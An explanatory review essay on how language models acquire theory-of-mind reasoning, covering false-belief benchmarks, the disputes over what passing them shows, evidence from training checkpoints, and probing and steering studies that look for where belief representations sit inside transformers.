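# How Language Models Acquire Social Reasoning, and Whether It Can Be Localised in a Few Parameters

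## What is meant by social reasoning in a language model, and by localising it?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to agents and to predict behaviour from them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 article on whether chimpanzees have this ability, and developmental psychologists have since built dozens of tests of when children acquire it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of writing to predict how a text continues. This basic training does not specifically target reasoning about minds, but many models now pass tests that psychologists wrote for children.

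Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about what those passes show, and some have begun to look for the parts of the models that produce them. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported that altering as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters sharply lowered its scores on such tests. Whether this means that social reasoning is localised in those parameters, or something much weaker, depends on how we define "social reasoning" and "localised".

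Researchers who study the internals of language models usually take social reasoning to mean theory of mind, and they usually measure it with the false-belief task. Broader test batteries exist, such as the one in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), which also covers hints, irony and social blunders.

### The false-belief task

James puts his keys in a drawer and goes out. While he is away, his sister moves them to a cabinet. Where will James look for his keys when he comes home?

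In a false-belief task, the right answer depends on a character's outdated belief, not on the true state of the world. For example, suppose someone moves keys from a drawer to a cabinet without James seeing. If the question is where James thinks the keys are, the right answer is the drawer, and a respondent who reports where they actually are will get it wrong.

A single right answer is weak evidence of social reasoning, because simple rules such as "people look where they left things" or "the character in these stories is always mistaken" also yield "drawer". Psychologists therefore add true-belief controls, matched stories in which the character knows the truth. In one control, James watches his sister move the keys. In another, she phones to tell him, and he believes her. The right answer in both is the cabinet, which neither rule gives. In a third, she takes the keys out of the drawer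 and puts them back, so they are still where James thinks they are.

The story about James is an unexpected-transfer task, a type that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 and that many people know as the Sally-Anne test. The other standard type is the unexpected-contents task. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) uses one in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside and reads the label, so she should expect chocolate.

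Scoring a language model on such a story takes some care. A model's direct output is a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The experimenter can therefore stop the text just before the answer ("James will look for the keys in the") and compare the probabilities of the two candidate words. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, do this with a log-odds score:

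$$\log_2 \frac{p(\text{start location})}{p(\text{end location})}$$

A positive score counts as correct in a false-belief story, and a score of zero or below counts as correct in a true-belief story. The method works even on partly trained models that cannot hold a conversation. However, it ignores every other word, so a model that gives "drawer" 2%, "cabinet" 1% and other words the remaining 97% still passes.

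The alternative is to let the model write a completion and grade it. Kosinski phrased his prompts so that the first word of the completion would reveal the model's answer, and sampled 1,000 completions of a prompt to estimate how stable that answer was. The wording of the prompt's final line affects the result under either method. Rivière and colleagues compared endings that mention belief outright ("thinks the book is in the") with endings that only imply it ("looks for the book in the"). The word "thinks" made models more likely to choose the outdated location, even in stories where the character had seen everything.

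### The dispute over what passing shows

Kosinski gave eleven models released between 2018 and 2023 a set of 40 tasks, split evenly between two types. Each task had a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four, with two prompts per story, one about the world and one about the character's belief. A model solved a task only if it got all 16 prompts right, which random guessing between two words would achieve about once in 65,000 tries. The smaller and older models solved none of the tasks. Two later ones, GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-old children. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

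GPT-3-davinci-003 scored 90% on the original stories, 60% after Kosinski revised them on reviewers' advice, and 20% after he added true-belief controls. Most of its apparent skill therefore came from something simpler than tracking beliefs. GPT-4's score fell less, from 95% to 75%.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, criticised the first version of Kosinski's study, which lacked those controls. When he made the popcorn bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave 95% probability to the completion that Sam believes it holds chocolate. When he stated that Sam cannot read, the figure was 98%. In a transfer story, he asked where the man who had moved a cat thought it was, and GPT-3.5 gave 99% to its old place. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average. A machine that answers a hundred small multiplications but fails completely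 on 213 times 261 has probably memorised a table, so nobody should conclude that it multiplies with 99% accuracy.

The argument is a good one against GPT-3.5, though the measurements were sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating instead of what she believes, "popcorn" was the likelier word in the transparent-bag version, but a stray double space in the prompt reversed this.

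Strachan and colleagues found that their human participants and all the models they tested performed at ceiling on standard false-belief stories. The GPT models did badly on alterations like Ullman's, as in his study, but a sample of 757 people also failed on half of them. The altered stories test more than reasoning about beliefs, because a respondent also has to work out that one can see through a transparent box, and may get that wrong before considering what anyone believes.

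*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) replaced handwritten alterations with an automatic search. The program assembles stories from a list of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object, telling someone a fact or watching in secret. It records who has witnessed what, so it can generate questions with reliable answers, and it steers the search towards stories that the target model answers badly. Accuracy fell as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. These were the lowest scores across 18 sets of actions, on stories selected to be difficult for the model being tested. On some sets that included small talk between characters, the same two models reached 77% and 75%. Sclar and colleagues also found that models struggled with state tracking, which means following where things are, regardless of what anyone believes.

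All of these results concern models from 2024 or earlier and are now out of date. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 made no errors on Sally-Anne stories, including second-order ones about what one character thinks another believes. On 14 new items built on Ullman's principles, Claude got full marks on ten and zero on the other four. With its reasoning switched off, it averaged 0.7 on the same ten. The four it failed were those in which a returning character could see the object, because the containers were transparent or the object stood on the furniture instead of in it. The other models mostly failed these too. Given how people did on such alterations, it is hard to know how much these failures count against the models.

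Other tests from 2026 support the same conclusion. One experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had respondents give probabilities instead of a single answer, to detect whether their own knowledge affected what they thought the character knew. GPT-5 assigned about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief and about 0% to the true location. On the false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), people scored 0.21 higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on average, and GPT-5 scored 0.46 higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

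*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and must pick the same word without communicating. When only one player knows the other's profession, that player should choose the word that fits the other's profession. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated in nearly 100% of games in this condition and in the easier one where both players are informed. Most of the other models managed only 20% to 30% when one player was informed. When neither was, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to reflect on its partner's knowledge. There were only ten scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, which may have helped it.

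Results for small models are much worse. These models matter here because researchers can alter only models whose parameters they have, so most work on internal parts uses open models far smaller than GPT-5 or Gemini. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B identified characters' mental states correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted their resulting behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Adding a reminder of the mental state to the prompt raised the second figure to 63.2%. Social reasoning in such a model may therefore involve at least two abilities, and a search for its location could find one and miss the other.

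Even a perfect benchmark score would not show how a model reaches its answers. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) object in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that benchmarks do not test for what psychologists mean by theory of mind, which is a causal model linking mental states to behaviour. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* for the kind of controls that animal researchers use to rule out associative learning. More behavioural tests can narrow the possible explanations, and so can examining the model's internals.

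### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer reads the vector at every token position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes its next-token probabilities from the residual stream at the final position. In the story about James, any information that affects the choice between "drawer" and "cabinet" therefore has to reach that position.

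Attention heads carry information there from other positions. Each head has its own weight matrices, which are tables of learned numbers. For the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$, the head computes a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The query stands for what position $i$ is looking for, the key for what a position has on offer, and the value for what it will hand over. The head multiplies the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the products into weights that sum to one:

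$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The head then averages the values with these weights, passes the average through an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$. A head whose query at the end of the story matches the key at "drawer" copies information about the drawer to the position where the model forms its answer.

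The other main component of a layer, the feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. In many recent models it uses three matrices, $W_{\text{Gate}}$, $W_{\text{Up}}$ and $W_{\text{Down}}$. The first two expand the vector into a longer list of intermediate numbers, and the third compresses that list back to the original size. Each entry in the intermediate list is a neuron.

The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ takes no account of how far apart two words are. Many models supply that information through rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position in the text. It splits each query and key into $d_h/2$ pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. At token position $p$, pair number $m$ turns through the angle

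$$\theta(p,m) = p \cdot b^{-2m/d_h}$$

so that a point with coordinates $(u, v)$ moves to

$$(u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta,\;\; u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is short for $\theta(p,m)$. The symbol $M(p,m)$ stands for the matrix that performs this rotation.

The base $b$ is a design choice that differs between models; Wu and colleagues write the formula with 50,000. When the head multiplies a rotated query with a rotated key, only the difference between the two angles survives:

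$$\sum_{m=0}^{d_h/2-1} (q_i^m)^\top M(j-i,\,m)\, k_j^m$$

The match between two words therefore depends on their content and the distance between them, not on their position in the text. Each pair of coordinates rotates at its own frequency. With $b = 50{,}000$ and $d_h = 128$, the pair $m=0$ completes a turn about every six tokens, while the last pair needs about 265,000. Fast pairs respond to small changes in word order, while slow pairs rotate so little over the length of a short story that they can preserve a match between distant words almost unchanged.

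The entries of all these matrices are parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text the model reads. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion parameters, so 0.001% of them would be about 80,000 numbers. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, including the queries, the neuron values and the residual stream at each position. They differ between the story in which James sees the move and the story in which he does not. Changing a parameter affects how the model handles every text, while changing an activation affects only one run. Claims about location can concern parameters or activations, and a finding about one does not translate directly into a finding about the other.

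### Four things "located here" can mean

The weakest reading of the claim that theory of mind is located in a few attention heads, or a short list of parameters, is that information about beliefs can be read there. A researcher can test this by recording activations at that location for many stories and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell whether the character's belief is true or false. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the information is present. However, the rest of the model may not use it, and a probe might do equally well in many other places.

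A different claim is that damaging particular parts of the model harms the ability. To test this, a researcher sets those parts to zero or to an average value and checks whether false-belief scores drop. Wu and colleagues intervened on parameters in this way. A drop shows that the intact model relies on those parts, but it cannot by itself separate the ability from whatever the ability needs in order to run. For example, a model may start predicting that James will go to the wrong place because it can no longer tell which location came first in the story, or because it can no longer read.

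Researchers can also test whether changing one part of the model produces the behaviour. They might copy an activation from a run in which James missed the move into a run in which he saw it, and see whether the answer switches from the cabinet to the drawer. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, did something similar. They pushed the outputs of 22 heads in a 14-billion-parameter model along a chosen direction, which shifted the model's preference from one location towards the other. Even when such a change works, the behaviour still depends on the rest of the model, because the 22 heads could not have processed the story on their own.

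The strongest claim is that only this ability depends on this part of the model, which is what most people take "social reasoning module" to mean. It takes the most work to establish, because researchers have to show that damaging that part leaves other abilities intact. Neuroscientists have evidence of this type for people: a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to matched stories about outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their model but did not find the same specificity. Largely the same heads mattered when a character's belief had gone out of date, when a photograph had, and when a variable in a Python program kept an old value, so the heads have an identifiable function that isn't specific to reasoning about minds.

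How the finding can be used depends on which of these claims is true. An auditor, who might be worried about deception or persuasion, can monitor whether a model tracks what its user believes by starting from a place where that information is readable, provided the model uses it. Someone who wants to edit the ability needs a place where a change alters the answers predictably. Removing the ability safely requires the strongest claim to be true, since otherwise the removal would also damage other skills. Yuheng Wu, the first author of the 0.001% study, warned in *Sparsity and Scaling*, a December 2025 talk, that developers who shrink a model by deleting parameters or storing them less precisely could wipe out its social reasoning without noticing. This could happen as long as damage to a few parameters harms the ability, even if those parameters also do other things.

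## When does the ability appear in training, and what comes before it?

Some developers save copies of a language model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers can test dozens of these checkpoints on the same false-belief stories to see when the model starts to answer correctly. Few developers publish checkpoints, so nearly all of the evidence comes from two families of open models, OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI.

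Training has two main parts. Pretraining on next-token prediction produces a base model. During post-training, developers adjust this model with much less data so that it follows instructions and gives answers people prefer.

### Model size and amount of text

Rivière and colleagues' 192 passages come from 12 stories, each in 16 versions. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and Marta later moves it to the fridge. The versions differ in whether David sees her move it, whether the last sentence begins "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the order in which the two places appear. Varying the order prevents a model from passing by always choosing the first or last place mentioned. The log-odds score should be positive when David missed the move.

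The researchers tested four Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the OLMo 2 models on 3.9 to 5 trillion. All the Pythia models stayed at chance throughout training, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite its 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, towards the end of the first and longest stage of pretraining. In a statistical analysis of all the checkpoints, model size and number of training tokens had a positive interaction (β = 0.07, both standardised), meaning extra text helped large models more than small ones.

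The rise during OLMo 2 13B's own training run is better evidence that the amount of text matters than the comparison with Pythia 12B. That comparison is suggestive because the models are nearly the same size and OLMo 2 13B was trained on about 17 times as much text, but the two model families also differ in the kind of text used and in how they were trained.

The timing of the rise is less clear. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 50 evenly spaced checkpoints of each OLMo 2 size, including a 32B model. They report that the 7B model needed at least 300 billion tokens to settle above chance, which is less than a tenth of its pretraining. Scores also fluctuated a good deal between checkpoints, so I would not trust any exact estimate of when the ability appears.

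*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 finished open models from five families on these passages. Accuracy was about 8 points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. It averaged 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. In 14 of the models, the log-odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The number of training tokens had no significant effect of its own, but the analysis did not test whether more text helps large models more than small ones.

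### What models learn first

Models learn grammar much earlier. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 7B on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammatical phenomena, and its accuracy passed 80% within 25 billion tokens. By that count, above-chance performance on the belief stories took about twelve times as much text. (The paper's main text puts the ratio at 25 and gives percentages that fit neither figure.) *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar order in Pythia and OLMo 3, where competence with word forms and syntax preceded stable representations of meaning. This order doesn't show that grammar makes belief reasoning possible, because many simple skills appear early in pretraining.

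It is more informative to compare belief questions with questions about the facts of the story, because a model that can't tell where the wine is, or who moved it, has little chance of working out what David believes about it. Rivière and colleagues therefore added questions about plain facts, such as where an object was at the start and end, and who put it in each place. They call the ability to answer these questions situation modelling. In OLMo 2 13B, accuracy on the factual questions generally rose earlier than accuracy on the belief questions and ended up higher, especially for questions about location.

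However, while the same model could usually identify the character who moved the object to its final place, it tended to name that character even when asked who had put the object in its original place. This bias lasted throughout pretraining, and rewording the questions did not remove it. So the model could report David's outdated belief about the wine but fail to identify him as the person who had stored it.

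The finished 13B model also got the second character's beliefs wrong. Marta moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is in every version of the story. But when the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge. Only the 14-million-parameter Pythia model did the same. The 13B model also leaned towards the garage if David had missed the move, even though the question was about Marta. In the researchers' statistical model, the choice of verb changed the odds between the two places by a factor of about nine, and David's knowledge changed them by a factor of about two and a half.

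A model that kept a separate record of what each character knows should not behave like this. One possible explanation is that OLMo 2 13B represents that someone in the story has outdated information, but only weakly links this to a particular name. Ordinary false-belief tests would not reveal the problem, because their questions are nearly always about the character who was away.

### The word "thinks"

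The verb matters for David too. The table shows how often each OLMo 2 model chose the right location at the end of pretraining, according to Kouwenhoven and colleagues. Each score covers 48 passages. The last column, the sum of the two scores minus 100, shows how much more often the model chose the old location when the character missed the move than when the character saw it. If a model's choices didn't depend on whether the character saw the move, this number would be about zero, whatever the model's other biases.

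| Model | Verb in last sentence | False belief | True belief | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1B | goes to get | 25% | 77% | 2 |
| 1B | thinks | 29% | 75% | 4 |
| 7B | goes to get | 4% | 100% | 4 |
| 7B | thinks | 56% | 69% | 25 |
| 13B | goes to get | 54% | 90% | 44 |
| 13B | thinks | 94% | 19% | 13 |
| 32B | goes to get | 83% | 75% | 58 |
| 32B | thinks | 98% | 35% | 33 |

The 13B model scored 94% on false-belief passages with "thinks", where the old location is the right answer, but it also chose the old location 81% of the time when the character had watched the move. Its performance with "goes to get" looks less impressive but is much better evidence that it takes account of what the character saw. With "goes to get", the 7B model almost always named the current location, so its above-chance score on false beliefs came entirely from the passages with "thinks".

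Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that scale helps with false beliefs and hurts with true ones. This is right about accuracy, but the results in the last column are somewhat more favourable. With "goes to get", the difference grows with each increase in model size and is large for the 13B and 32B models.

Part of the late rise may also reflect a new bias rather than a new ability. Rivière and colleagues observed that near the end of the 13B model's pretraining, accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" suddenly fell, just as accuracy on false-belief passages without it suddenly rose. A general shift towards answering with the old location would produce both changes. It can't be the whole explanation, since the model still got 90% of the true-belief passages with "goes to get" right.

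The effect has a sensible linguistic explanation. Somebody who knows that the wine is in the fridge would normally say that David "knows" it is there, and would use "thinks" when he might be wrong. "Thinks" therefore hints that David may be wrong, which linguists call an anti-presupposition. A model could learn this from ordinary text, without any stories about hidden objects. In the data that Trott and colleagues analysed, from 613 participants who each read one passage, "thinks" also made people more likely to choose the old location. The size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. The bias is therefore not unique to machines, although in the larger OLMo 2 models it is strong enough to ruin their true-belief scores.

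Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether they could produce the same effect without the word "thinks". They computed the difference between an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B's activations on passages with "thinks" and on matched passages without it, then added this vector to the activations for a story not used to compute it. At layers 10 to 12, adding the vector made the model better at false-belief passages without "thinks" and worse at the matching true-belief ones. Subtracting it from true-belief passages with "thinks" improved the answers. However, adding it to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps because accuracy was already near its ceiling and the vector disrupted the model's processing. Even so, the experiment shows that adding a vector to a model's activations can raise its false-belief score without improving how well it tracks who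 saw what.

### What fine-tuning adds

OLMo 2's developers released the model after each stage of post-training. It first imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), and finally practises on tasks with checkable solutions (reinforcement learning). Rivière and colleagues found that the 13B model's accuracy changed little across these stages on passages with "thinks", but rose markedly on false-belief passages without the word. The latter are the most informative passages because neither the verb nor the object's real location favours the right answer.

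Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the smaller OLMo 2 models' false-belief scores rose somewhat, mostly during the first two stages. True-belief scores mostly stayed the same, but the 32B model's fell sharply. Across all 17 models in the study, from six families, instruction-tuned versions depended less on the word "thinks" than base models did, while versions with further training in reasoning depended on it more.

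This last result seems to contradict de Haan and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes models more robust on such tasks. The results probably differ because Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next word, so a reasoning model could not write out the chain of thought that its training was meant to improve.

Pretraining seems to account for most of the ability that these tests detect in open models. The OLMo 2 13B base model and its instruction-tuned versions were among the top performers in the study by Trott and colleagues. Presenting the passages to instruction-tuned models as questions, the format they were trained on, raised their average only from 59.4% to 62%.

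Fine-tuning directly on theory-of-mind puzzles has much larger effects, but researchers disagree about what the models learn. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), reinforcement learning raised scores on the benchmarks used for training by 40 to 60 percentage points or more, but the models did no better than before on a benchmark held out of training. One model got over 90% on two-choice questions about false beliefs in a set of conversations, yet showed no meaningful improvement when it had to answer with a list about the same conversations.

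*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that imitating correct answers works about as well as reinforcement learning on some of these benchmarks. After such training, a model with only half a billion parameters scored 88% on fourth-order questions, which involve four nested levels of what one person thinks another thinks. I doubt that a model this small had acquired a deep understanding of other minds. The training also reduced scores on a set of school mathematics problems to nearly zero.

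*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that several popular benchmarks allow shortcuts. After the affected data was removed, reinforcement learning that included written reasoning carried over to other datasets and to altered stories better than imitation did. If the paper is right, the earlier failures reflect poor training data more than a limit on what fine-tuning can teach. Either way, training on these puzzles gives models concentrated practice that ordinary post-training does not, so these studies provide little evidence about where existing chatbots got the ability.

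### How models might acquire the ability

The simplest explanation, that models learn which words tend to go together, fits the effect of "thinks" very well. But associations with single words can't explain why OLMo 2 13B and 32B responded so differently to true-belief and false-belief passages with the same final sentence. A preference for the first or last location can't explain it either, because the stories balance the order.

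"Language statistics" can also mean, more broadly, everything a model can learn by predicting text. Trott and colleagues tested whether this is enough to explain how people answer. They used each model's log-odds to predict the participants' choices, then checked whether it helped to know if the character had seen the move. This improved the predictions for all 41 models, so none of them captured everything that people take from the stories. The best model accounted for only 26% of the variation in people's answers between passages.

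So pretraining on text can produce some sensitivity to beliefs, but these models showed less of it than people do. This is weak evidence about what text could teach in principle, because larger or better-trained models might close the gap. Some closed models already do far better on similar stories, but they have also had extensive post-training that their developers don't describe, so they are a poor test of what pretraining alone can do.

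Models may instead memorise the plot of Sally-Anne stories, which appear in textbooks, articles and web pages. A model could learn that when someone leaves the room in such a story, the answer is the object's old location. This would explain the failures on Ullman's altered stories. It is also consistent with the larger OLMo 2 models' tendency to attribute false beliefs to characters who saw everything.

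Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo's training data for the 192 passages. The web crawl included pages that link to the dataset, but not the passages themselves, and they found no exact matches in the post-training data. They could therefore rule out word-for-word memorisation with some confidence, but the model may still have learned a template. The best test would be to pretrain a model on text with every story of this kind removed. They propose this, but nobody seems to have done it.

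A third account is that models learn a general ability to keep track of things and apply it to beliefs. Models usually learn to say where an object is before they learn to say where a character believes it is, which supports this account. Sahin and colleagues also found that largely the same attention heads matter for beliefs, photographs and Python variables, which would be surprising if the model had only memorised a plot about people leaving rooms. They caution that their stimuli were regular enough for a model to succeed by using a very abstract template.

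*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) compared base models with versions trained further on large amounts of code, testing how well each followed the contents of boxes through a series of changes. Code training helped Llama 2 13B and 70B and the DeepSeek models, but had little effect on Llama 2 7B. The benefit makes sense because programs are full of variables whose values change. Nobody in this line of work has checked whether code training also improves false-belief scores.

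The errors about Marta count against a strong version of the tracking account, because OLMo 2 13B does not reliably distinguish who did what from who knows what.

The checkpoint studies suggest that post-training makes an existing ability easier to elicit, especially when the wording gives no hint. Post-training is unlikely to have created the ability in the models they studied, since the larger base models already had part of it.

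These accounts can all be partly true, and a model may move from one kind of solution to another. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes such a shift in a small transformer trained from scratch on 17-line programs. In these programs, a variable could be set to a number or to another variable, and the model had to find one variable's value by following a chain of up to four assignments.

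At first, the model learned only that the answer was a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model started picking numbers from the first two lines, where the answer often was. Much later in training, it learned to follow the chains and passed 99.9%. When the researchers traced the finished model's computation, they found that the early shortcut was still there, and that the general method worked on top of it and overrode it when necessary. If something similar happens with belief stories, a mature model could contain both a stereotyped response to "thinks" and a real ability to track what a character saw. This is speculative, since a toy model of variable assignments is very different from a language model reading about David and Marta.

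### Links to training data and to attention heads

No published study appears to link the rise in false-belief scores to particular training data or to the formation of particular attention heads, though there is related work on both questions.

The closest study of training data is *Capability Provenance in Language Models* by Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), which used influence functions to estimate how much each training document contributed to a model's answer. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), the team sampled about 5.7 million of the 1.26 billion documents behind Olmo 3, sorted them into 576 categories, and compared the documents' influence on four benchmarks. Answers on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, depended unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer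 threads. Dialogue-rich writing also had more influence on a science reasoning benchmark than on tests of factual knowledge, so its benefit may not be specific to social reasoning.

When the team then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. According to an abstract on the website of MATS, a research fellowship programme, this held for two other open models, but the categories that mattered differed between them, so it is hard to recommend any one kind of text. SocialIQA also doesn't test false beliefs, so nobody knows whether removing the novels would make a model fail questions like the one about David, who missed the move.

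Researchers have timed the formation of attention heads for simpler skills. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) points out that they probably form before the first public checkpoint of an OLMo model, at about 4 billion tokens. This is far too early for their first appearance to explain the rise in performance on belief stories, although later mechanisms may build on them.

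*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) follows a more elaborate skill through OLMo 2's checkpoints. From the first checkpoint tested, the models could copy a label that recurred in the prompt. Between 315 and 839 billion training tokens, the 1B model also learned to withhold a label that did not recur. The 7B model could mostly do this by 42 billion. The last ability to appear in both models was retrieving a label by its class. So components that work together can appear hundreds of billions of tokens apart, and a larger model can acquire one of them much sooner than a smaller one.

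A head that matters for false beliefs in a finished model may not have had that role when the ability first appeared. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The overall algorithm stayed the same, but different heads could take over parts of it as training went on. Sahin and colleagues state that their experiments do not address whether the heads they found arise in pretraining or in post-training. Repeating their analysis on the checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B or 32B could show when the heads arise and whether they form before the false-belief scores rise.

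## How does a trained model work out what a character believes?

Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives past it. Once she is out of sight, the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got about 97% of such false-belief questions right in tests by Sahin and colleagues. To answer one correctly, it has to connect the truck with two streets, register that Alice missed the move, pick the earlier street, and bring that street's name to the last token position, where it produces the answer. No study has traced all of these steps in a single model. Several groups have traced some of them in different models and with different stories, and their findings are fairly consistent.

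### What probes can read

Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and recorded the output of every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct at the last token. They then trained linear probes on each head, one to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would think it was true.

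Probes could read the answer to the factual question from many attention heads, and the best probes were right about 98% of the time. For what Noor believed, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers reached up to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On some heads, a probe could distinguish all four combinations of fact and belief with 79% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

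Noor's view is harder to read because it depends on the combination of what the statement claims and what she saw. She would agree with "almond milk" and disagree with "oat milk" if she saw the swap, and do the opposite if she missed it. Neither fact on its own counts for or against her agreement, so a linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, can't work out her view if the two facts are stored separately. When a linear probe succeeds, the model must already have combined them, at least in part.

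A probe can also succeed by picking up on quirks of the stories. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, used control tasks to rule this out. In a typical control task, researchers train the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to the question of interest. If this second probe does just as well, the first probe's success is poor evidence about the model. Bortoletto and colleagues concluded that the representations of other people's beliefs were structured rather than by-products of spurious correlations, and that they improved substantially with model size and fine-tuning.

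These representations were also brittle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers this work, reports that irrelevant changes to the prompt disturbed the representation of a character's belief, while the representation of the actual situation stayed fairly stable. This resembles how models behave on reworded tests, which suggests that some of the failures begin before the model starts to choose an answer. Bortoletto and colleagues corrected some wrong answers by editing the activations directly.

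### Readable information need not be used

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model relies on the information their probes had found. They used a technique called steering, adding a vector to the outputs of the 16 most informative heads while the model answered questions. If a probe has learned the direction in which Noor's agreement increases, pushing the activations that way should make the model answer from her point of view.

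It did not. The table gives accuracy on questions about what the character believes. The last column is the share of stories for which the model got both the false-belief and true-belief versions right.

| Model | Direction added | False belief | True belief | Both right |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | none | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | character agrees | 30% | 96% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | character agrees, statement false | 66% | 85% | 58% |
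| DeepSeek-7B | none | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B | character agrees | 50% | 73% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-7B | character agrees, statement false | 74% | 63% | 38% |

The direction that worked came from the probes that separated all four combinations. It strengthened the model's representation of the character agreeing with the statement and weakened its representation of the statement being true. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for what is true is so strong that the character's view has no effect until something weakens that signal.

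Steering nearly doubled the share of stories for which Mistral got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right, so it made the model better at telling the versions apart. In DeepSeek, that share hardly changed. DeepSeek improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones, much as happens when a prompt contains the word "thinks", so the steering may have done little more than push the model towards the outdated answer in both versions.

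The same vector also worked on other tasks. It raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% at predicting what a mistaken character would do, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stayed at about 57.5%. So the direction is related to beliefs in particular, although it is easier to preserve other skills when adding a vector than when removing part of the model.

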